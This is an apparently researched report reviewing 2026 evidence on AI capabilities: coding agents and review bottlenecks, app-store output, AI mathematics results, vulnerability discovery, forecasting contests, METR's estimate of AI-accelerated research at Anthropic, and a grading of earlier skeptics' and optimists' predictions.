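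Code review changed more. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the paper, describes a junior engineer the researchers interviewed. The only person who could approve changes to the junior engineer's project was a senior engineer who had time to review them about once a week.

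Chen and Stratton updated the paper on November 14 with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) writes in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the new version supports the view that developers now produce code faster than they can read it.

### How much a bottleneck can explain

Even flawless code would have brought these firms only a modest gain. Writing and testing code makes up roughly 25–35% of software development, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). In the earlier example of a programmer's week, where coding took up 30% of the time, tripling the speed of coding made the whole week's work only 1.25 times as fast, and instant coding made it 1.43 times as fast.

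The agents in Chen and Stratton's data had a much smaller effect than that. If 30% more code means that coding became 1.3 times as fast, the whole project goes

1/(0.7 + 0.3/1.3) ≈ 1.07

times as fast. A 7% gain is below the 12% that the data rule out. The count of completed issues therefore can't distinguish good code held up by a bottleneck from code that added nothing.

But this calculation assumes that teams move the time they save into the other stages. If they did, they would write only 7% more code in total, but these firms wrote 30% more and opened 23% more pull requests. Since the issues did not get bigger, either unfinished pull requests piled up, teams abandoned more of them, or each issue took more code.

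Chen and Stratton built a model of software production in which AI changes both the amount and the quality of the code sent for review. Either change can create a review bottleneck. In an invented example, a team opens 8 pull requests a day and its reviewers can do 12 reviews. One pull request in five needs a second review, so the team needs 9.6 reviews a day and the reviewers can keep up. Agents then raise the number of pull requests by 23%, to 9.84 a day.

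If code quality stays the same, the team needs 11.8 reviews a day. This is just within the reviewers' limit of 12, so finished work also rises by 23%. If two in five pull requests now need a second review, the team needs 13.8 reviews a day. With only 12, it can finish about 8.6 pull requests a day, 7% more than before. A moderate drop in quality can therefore remove most of the gain, even if reviewers eventually accept all the code they look at.

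Waiting times would grow in both cases, because reviewers have almost no time to spare even when the code is good. Longer review times alone therefore don't show that a team is finishing less. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes how the problem can get worse over several months, as bugs appear and senior engineers have to repair old code as well as review new code.

### From lines of code to apps that people use

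Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found the same pattern at more stages of the work. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active on the same date a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents, such as Claude Code, edit files while the developer watches.

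| Stage | Effect of autocomplete | Effect of supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

A newer kind of agent, which works unsupervised, added commits equal to another 34% of the developer's earlier output. Together, the three effects add up to roughly the headline 180% increase in commits. The matching increase for releases is 30%, which includes nothing for unsupervised agents because they can't release software themselves. These totals combine different groups of developers, and the autocomplete users date from 2022.

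The 180% figure also overstates growth in total code because it averages each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by 11%. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

Developers may also try a new tool just as they get busy. To see how much this mattered, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose 23% after developers started using Docker, which packages software to run on different computers. Some of that rise may be a real benefit of Docker. Both products had much smaller effects than the AI tools at every stage, so busy periods probably don't explain most of the gains.

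Demirer and colleagues also estimated how far human effort limits each stage. In their model, the output of one stage combines with human work to produce the output of the next. If the output of a stage grows by a factor *A* and the human work stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor of

(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponents come from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human work. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 54% more files, close to the measured 51%. Even unlimited code would raise the number of files by only 59%.

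The researchers chose the numbers in the formula to fit the autocomplete results, so the close match is not independent evidence. The results for supervised agents are more informative. The formula predicts only about a third of their measured gains in files, commits and pull requests, so these agents must have helped with later stages as well as with writing code. Pass-through could therefore improve as agents take over more of the work between writing code and releasing it.

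Developers added 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month to Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. The number of new browser extensions in the Chrome Web Store also more than doubled, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But use of new software did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

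Many of the extra apps may be bad, but a good app can also go unnoticed among 100,000 others because people have limited time for apps. Demirer and colleagues can't separate these explanations. They also have no data on software that companies build for their own use, which doesn't need to attract the public.

### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

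AI may not have caused the whole increase. Developers opened about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and with further use their output rose to about 1.46 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase happened at about the same time for all developers, whether or not they had AI. Better models and AI reviewers could have caused it, but so could pressure to meet the target. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because two of their other methods gave average gains of under 20%.

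The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests for new features roughly doubled, and those for bug fixes rose 2.6 times. The increase in fixes could mean that developers were clearing old faults or that they were repairing new ones made by AI. Without data from the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell which, or measure whether the company completed more projects.

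The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that quality held up, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing a change, and people were checking less. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

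Some of this decline might have happened without agents. Awan (2026) studied 669 developers and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived, but the same changes occurred in projects without agents. However, each reviewer's load doubled at He and colleagues' company, which is an obvious reason to review less carefully.

The company was also unusually well suited to AI. It put no limit on spending, and Claude Code alone cost $856 per developer in April 2026. The gain from adopting AI was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down, also took place in large, mature projects.

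### Where the studies agree and clash

All three studies found more code and more pull requests. The two that also measured finished software, one by Chen and Stratton and the other by Demirer and colleagues, found that it grew much less. Merged pull requests doubled at the company He and colleagues studied, but this does not contradict the other two studies, because a merged pull request is only a step toward a finished feature. Faros AI found a similar difference in data on more than 10,000 developers. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks.

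The studies disagree about how much agents increase pull requests, and differences in who they counted could explain most of the disagreement. Chen and Stratton's 23% increase is an average over whole firms, including people who rarely or never used the tools. Demirer and colleagues' 65% increase is for individuals who had chosen to use agents, many of whom had written little code before. The estimates from He and colleagues, roughly 50% to 109%, come from a company that pushed everyone to use AI as much as possible.

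They also disagree about whether newer models help. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits among early Claude Code users rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In the study by He and colleagues, AI users gained no more than non-users after that release or two others. But this test was weak because only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release. It also couldn't detect benefits that reached the whole company at once, such as better AI reviewers. Demirer and colleagues' result is more convincing on this point, though it concerns code written, not software released.

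### Poor code or good code in a queue

Two explanations fit the low pass-through from extra code to finished software. Much of the extra code may be poor, as skeptics argue, and maintainers in METR's study did reject many patches that had passed their tests. Or the code may be good but have to wait for people. Either way, there would be a lot more code and little more finished software, so measuring output more precisely won't show which explanation is right.

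How pull requests move through review is more useful evidence. If good code is just waiting longer for a reviewer, it should need no more revision than before, but if the code is poor, reviewers should send more of it back. Pipeline Mag reports that at Chen and Stratton's firms, requested changes per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed the same. This is the best evidence for the skeptics in these records, although some firms had tightened their approval rules after outages, which could explain part of the increase.

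He and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision and drew 9% more comments than other pull requests, but they went through no more rounds of revision. However, the company decided which pull requests to label as AI-written, and these may have been safer changes.

If reviewers are letting bad code through, more faults should appear after release. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by DORA, Google's software delivery research program, that linked AI adoption to faster but less stable delivery. In the Faros data, bugs rose by 9%, far less than pull requests did. Neither result comes from an experiment, and neither suggests that most of the extra code is defective.

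A company could test the two accounts by giving some randomly chosen teams more reviewers. Those teams should soon complete more issues if good code is waiting, but if the code is poor, the new reviewers will mostly send it back. The company could also ask reviewers to judge AI and human changes without knowing which is which, as METR did with open-source projects. A third test is whether pass-through rises as models improve and the number of reviewers stays the same. It should rise if poor drafts were the problem, because fewer would need a second look. If reviewers lacked time even for good code, more code would only make the queue longer.

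For now, the most likely explanation is a mixture of the two. At many firms, agents' drafts seem to need more correction, which takes up the time of reviewers who were already busy. The records support the skeptics' argument that economic value lags well behind what models can do, but they don't show that the models' abilities are an illusion. Useless code would not lead to 20% more releases, and a company could not keep adding it to its products for months without having to undo a larger share of changes.

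### Employment

Employment figures are even weaker evidence of what models can do. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in engineers, so a sizable loss of engineering jobs remains possible. Even a precise figure would be hard to interpret. Firms might keep all their engineers even if the agents are excellent, because they want more software or need engineers to review the agents' code. Firms might also cut jobs when the agents are poor, either because managers expect too much of the agents or because the firms would have made the cuts anyway and are blaming AI. Hiring also depends on interest rates and sales.

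## Results outside any benchmark: mathematics, security, forecasting and AI research

Company records mostly describe ordinary work, much of which resembles a model's training data. In 2026, AI systems also solved problems that nobody had solved before and forecast events that had not yet happened. Leaked answers can't explain these results, because nobody knew the answers yet. But companies announce successes more readily than failures, and a single success shows that a model can do something, but not how often it fails or how much all the attempts cost.

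### Near-perfect scores on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 48 problems. The best Tier 4 score was about 5% in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

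OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 tasks. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If OpenAI's access had inflated its scores, its models should have done better on the 28 shared problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the withheld ones. On the easier tiers, it did somewhat better on shared problems. Chance could explain either difference, so there is no clear sign of leakage. If the revised Tier 4 still has a similar number of withheld problems, Astra must have solved nearly all of them, because it can have failed only a problem or so in the whole tier.

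Somebody already knew the answer to every FrontierMath problem, though. Open problems show whether the same ability extends to questions without a known answer.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because most points have four neighbors and each pair involves two points.

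Shrinking the grid gives more pairs one unit apart. If neighboring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, two points five grid steps apart in a straight line are one unit apart. Most points in a large grid have 12 such partners: four are five steps away along a row or column, and eight are three steps along one and four along the other. That makes about 6*n* pairs. A spacing of 1/65 gives most points 36 partners, or about 18*n* pairs.

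Finer spacings help only when the grid has many more points, so the number of pairs per point grows very slowly. Erdős's construction gives *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, and most experts agreed.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed *δ* > 0, the model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*. The points of a square grid correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with ones from more complicated number systems, which have many more differences of length one.

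In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a simpler version of the proof. They build a regular pattern of points in a space whose dimension grows with a number *f*, then project it onto the plane. The result has at most *B*^*f* points and at least *A*^*f*/2 pairs that are a unit distance apart, where *A* and *B* are fixed and *A* is larger. The number of pairs is therefore at least about the number of points raised to the power ln *A*/ln *B*, which is greater than 1 and stays the same as *f* grows.

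In their version, *δ* is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, a Princeton mathematician and one of the paper's nine contributors, showed that *δ* can be 0.014. Even then, *n*^1.014 is only about 1.2 million for a million points, fewer than the pairs in an ordinary grid. The result matters because Erdős's conjecture was about how fast the number of pairs can grow.

People contributed a good deal. Erdős posed the question, and OpenAI's staff chose a collection of his problems to test the model on. The model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's Codex tool to improve the explanation. Outside mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. For example, the model's argument needed several prime numbers with special properties, and Sawin saw that one was enough. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a computer-checked version of the proof, written in the language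 Lean, that runs to 14,831 lines and assumes only two earlier theorems.

Contamination can't plausibly explain a proof of something that most experts thought was false. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. It used tools that number theorists had known for years, though no one had used them to solve this problem. Tim Gowers, another of the nine, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

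### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first.

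On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Under the conjecture, every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) describes the map, which takes three numbers and has a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere. It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse.

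Tao notes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. For a map of this degree, keeping the determinant constant can require 1,329 of the determinant's coefficients to be zero, far more than the number of coefficients one can choose in the map. A more natural way to understand Fable's map is as a version of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, restricted to a set of pairs that has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space. The product (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) can come from (*x* − 1) and (*x*² − 5*x* + 6), from (*x* − 2) and (*x*² − 4*x* + 3), or from (*x* − 3) and (*x*² − 3*x* + 2). The product alone doesn't determine which pair was multiplied, but someone who knows that the factors are close to one of these pairs can recover them.

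Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published a computer-checked proof within two days, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge's announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. Gao (2026) then built counterexamples in every higher dimension, in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. Gao says that the main idea was his and that Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing. The two papers make the result very secure, but they don't show how many other conjectures people had tried with Fable without success.

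### How often the models succeed, and at what cost

Better evidence on success rates comes from groups that tried many problems and reported how many they attempted. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that a Google DeepMind team's agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. At $300 per attempt, each solution would have cost about $12,000. That is cheap for a new theorem, but an agent that fails 97% of the time would be useless for most jobs. The rate also isn't comparable with a benchmark score, because the list includes only problems that people have failed to solve or haven't tried.

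An earlier team led by Google DeepMind had gone through 700 conjectures that a public database listed as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. A problem may therefore be listed as open only because nobody has found the paper that solved it. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two AI enthusiasts in their early twenties, learned this on Christmas morning in 2025. Barreto announced that a model had solved Erdős Problem 333, and a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in 1977. A model might reproduce such a solution from its training data, so a literature search is as important for these claims as a contamination check is for a benchmark.

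Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728 within two weeks, and nobody found an earlier solution. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they led it to treat problems as easier than they were. Price also had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each solution, and repeated this until the argument seemed to work. The same model would have looked less capable without these methods.

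Checking a proof can take more work than generating it. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database, told Quanta Magazine that people without the background to verify AI output now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that nobody has read. Companies likewise struggle to review code as fast as agents write it. Formal verification helps, and Barreto used a tool called Aristotle to check the solution to Problem 728. But someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question.

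OpenAI later measured how often its models could solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing. These success rates are more informative than a single success, but the company chose the problem because a model had already solved it. Listing the problems in advance and publishing every attempt would give a fairer estimate.

### Software flaws found faster than people fix them

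Security researchers can often check an AI system's claim by running the attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test in which a model must turn known flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, a similar test, the scores were 42.4% and 30.3%. Existing tests like these use known flaws that may appear in training data, so OpenAI also tested Astra on flaws from June to August 2026.

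Previously unknown flaws are better evidence. By mid-November, more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck, a security company, attributes most of the increase to AI. The count also depends on how hard people look, and many flaws are minor. But the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the additional flaws don't seem to be mostly trivial.

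Repairs have been much slower. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% of the total were marked as fixed. Some reports may have been recent, and the ledger may omit some fixes. Still, finding a flaw doesn't make software safer until a maintainer confirms it, writes and tests a repair, and releases it.

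The ledger records only discoveries, so it can't show how often a search finds nothing or how many false alarms people had to discard.

### Forecasting events that have not happened

A forecasting contest avoids both leaked answers and selective reporting, because entrants commit to their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome and the organizers score all of them. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest run by the forecasting website Metaculus, people and AI systems answer about 50 questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people came first and second in an earlier cup and an AI system came third. In September 2026 an AI system won for the first time and another came second, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

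With only about 50 questions, luck has a large effect on who wins. If the strongest entrants were equally skilled and half of them were AI systems, AI systems would take both top places about a quarter of the time. One cup therefore shows that the best AI systems can compete with the best people, but not that they are better.

Larger comparisons show a similar level of skill and rapid improvement. Metaculus ran a separate tournament from January to April 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. A team of the best bots finished 1.25 points per question behind a team of professional forecasters. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. A year earlier, the bots had trailed by 20 points. However, combining forecasts helped the bots, since nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Wilson's *FutureEval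 Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports another statistical tie, with the professionals 0.26 points ahead.

ForecastBench, which also uses questions about future events, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets. AI systems first matched the superforecasters on the data questions. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that a system from the company Cassi has since ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions too. Some systems may borrow from forecasts that people publish online, so these results don't prove that AI could do as well without human forecasters, though that may not matter to a company that just wants accurate forecasts.

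### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies could have the clearest evidence of whether AI helps with real research, because they use their best models every day. METR staff spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying progress at Anthropic. They examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, so if the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8 and other causes 0.2. METR ruled out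 faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version. METR told readers how much was missing, and it took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of the models. Its conclusion deserves more weight than a company's own announcement, but less than a study with published data.

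The main public evidence also comes from benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had risen on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

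A constant exaggeration in benchmark scores would cancel out when METR compared the two rates, but if developers have tuned models more to benchmarks since October 2025, that could look like faster progress. The index is therefore weak evidence against the view that scores have become less meaningful. METR's redacted evidence might counter that view, but only people who have seen it can judge.

The conclusion also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no lasting change in the rate, but argues that the unreleased models METR included rule this out. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

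Doubling the overall rate of progress would require a much larger speedup for individual researchers. Cotra points out that only part of a model's improvement comes from better methods, and the rest comes from extra training compute. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, researchers might have to find better methods two to three times as fast. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labor × experimental compute), so with no extra compute for experiments, doubling the rate takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times.

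Because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research speeds up, Cotra thinks the necessary speedup may now be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold. These figures are close, but both are uncertain. Cotra's depends on METR's estimate and several rough assumptions, and the staff's reports may be unreliable, since developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how much AI was helping them. Still, Cotra's calculation shows how a very large speedup in some people's work could produce only a modest gain for the company.

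METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or language model can grade (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Mathematics, security and forecasting favor AI because results in these fields can also be checked, by verifying a proof, running an attack or waiting for an event. Models have done less well at judging which questions are worth asking. According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might do so soon. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

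## What skeptics predicted from 2025 onward, and how it came out

From the end of 2024, both skeptics and optimists made dated forecasts about AI. These are harder to reinterpret afterward than general complaints about benchmarks, although forecasters can still choose things that are easy to predict. Marcus's *Review of past predictions* lists 25 predictions for 2025, sorted by confidence. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the boldest public claims, mostly by optimists. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results.

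The table grades some of the clearest forecasts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus: agents will be far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Right |
| Marcus: valuations of major AI companies could start to fall | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Wrong |
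| Marcus: no AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Late 2025 | End of 2027 | Holding |
| Daniel Litt, mathematician: no AI system will write a top-level paper on its own | March 2025 | 2030 | Conceded in August 2026 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: AI will not clearly beat trained people at forecasting world events | April 2025 | No date | Holding, with a tie |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic: AI will write 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed |
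| Sam Altman, OpenAI: agents may join the workforce | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than any one human | April 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| *AI 2027* scenario: the largest AI company will earn $38 billion a year | April 2025 | September 2026 | Too low, at about $65 billion |

### Marcus's predictions for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2025, Marcus counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. The count is plausible, but many of the predictions were safe. Few people expected copyright lawsuits to stop that year, or AI to replace a tenth of the workforce.

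The predictions about reliability were more useful. Marcus expected invented facts and reasoning errors to continue, and agents to be "endlessly hyped" but "far from reliable." In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so he was right about agents. But "far from reliable" would also describe an agent that completed 16%, so readers could not tell from his list that the rate was about to rise sixfold.

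Marcus did worse on the speed of progress. The same review of 2025 said that many would agree scaling had reached "a point of diminishing returns". METR has since found that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling about twice as fast as before. Better training methods or scaffolds could produce such gains even if larger models had stopped helping. But Todd thinks that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, kept producing gains too. Todd also recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics. Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

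For 2026, Marcus again ruled out AGI and expected household robots to remain "all demo and very little product". Both predictions have held so far. He also expected a growing political backlash against AI, and by July Narayanan was describing one. Marcus's prediction that researchers would put more work into alternatives to language models is too vague to grade.

Marcus predicted that 2025 would be remembered as the peak of the bubble, when Wall Street began to lose confidence. That looks wrong so far. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Customers have clearly not lost interest, though revenue is not profit and share prices could still collapse.

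### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, set out a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if he lost, and Brundage would give $20,000 if he lost, so the bet favors Brundage only if his chance of winning is above about 91%. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

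A panel of judges will decide the outcome, so the states below are provisional.

| Task | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Plausible, not yet judged |
| Do the same for a new novel | Probably feasible; Metaculus forecasters gave 99% for a similar task by 2030 |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality with no invented facts | Uncertain, because models still invent facts |
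| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Partly shown, by high scores on the simple games in ARC-AGI-3 |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Uncertain, because one invented case would spoil a brief |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Not shown; models still fail on much smaller changes |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | Not shown |
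| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Not shown |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries | Strong candidates in mathematics |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably feasible, but the test requires 20 successes out of 20 |

On September 2, Marcus (2026) put the number of solved tasks at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. Six days later, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, with a quantity such as speed growing without limit. OpenAI's solution, a vortex, shows that they can.

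The judges could still disagree about whether this counts as a discovery, which requires "little or no human involvement". The mathematician Diego Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that nobody believed in such a breakdown ten years ago. But opinion had already begun to change after Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found strong evidence in 2013 that a simpler set of fluid equations could break down. Fortune (2026) described the story behind OpenAI's announcement as controversial and acrimonious, which may complicate any decision about credit.

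In one respect, the bet's terms are more lenient toward AI than Marcus's count, because a task counts if it is technically feasible at modest cost, even if nobody has built the product. The two suggest that modest cost could mean $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. However, a separate system made from scratch for each task would not qualify.

The books and screenplays make the bet hard for Brundage to win. If the judges reject both, AI must succeed at all eight of the other tasks. Even if each had an independent 90% chance, Brundage would win only 43% of the time (0.9^8). In practice, a more capable model would do better at several tasks at once, which improves the odds. The coding task may be the biggest obstacle among the eight. No model was consistently right on most of the tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, and the bet requires more than 20 times as much code as a typical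 solution there, with no bugs.

### A mathematician's early concession

Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who had helped clarify the proof task in that bet, made a separate bet with the entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu in March 2025. Litt gave three-to-one odds that AI would not, by 2030, produce papers on its own that matched the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to human experts'. By February 2026, Litt was writing, "I now expect to lose this bet," according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

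Litt conceded the bet in August, after OpenAI published ten new results in mathematics, and lost $750. In an interview for Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt said that no AI paper had yet met the standard but that one soon would, so the concession rested on a forecast.

Litt had assumed that a system able to write one paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, could write any paper published there. But the models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. The models still lacked many human skills, though their enormous knowledge made up for some of them. So Litt was wrong about the timing, but the skeptics were still right to warn against inferring a general ability from one impressive result.

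### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, even if models are strong, because new methods, useful products and widespread adoption each take time.

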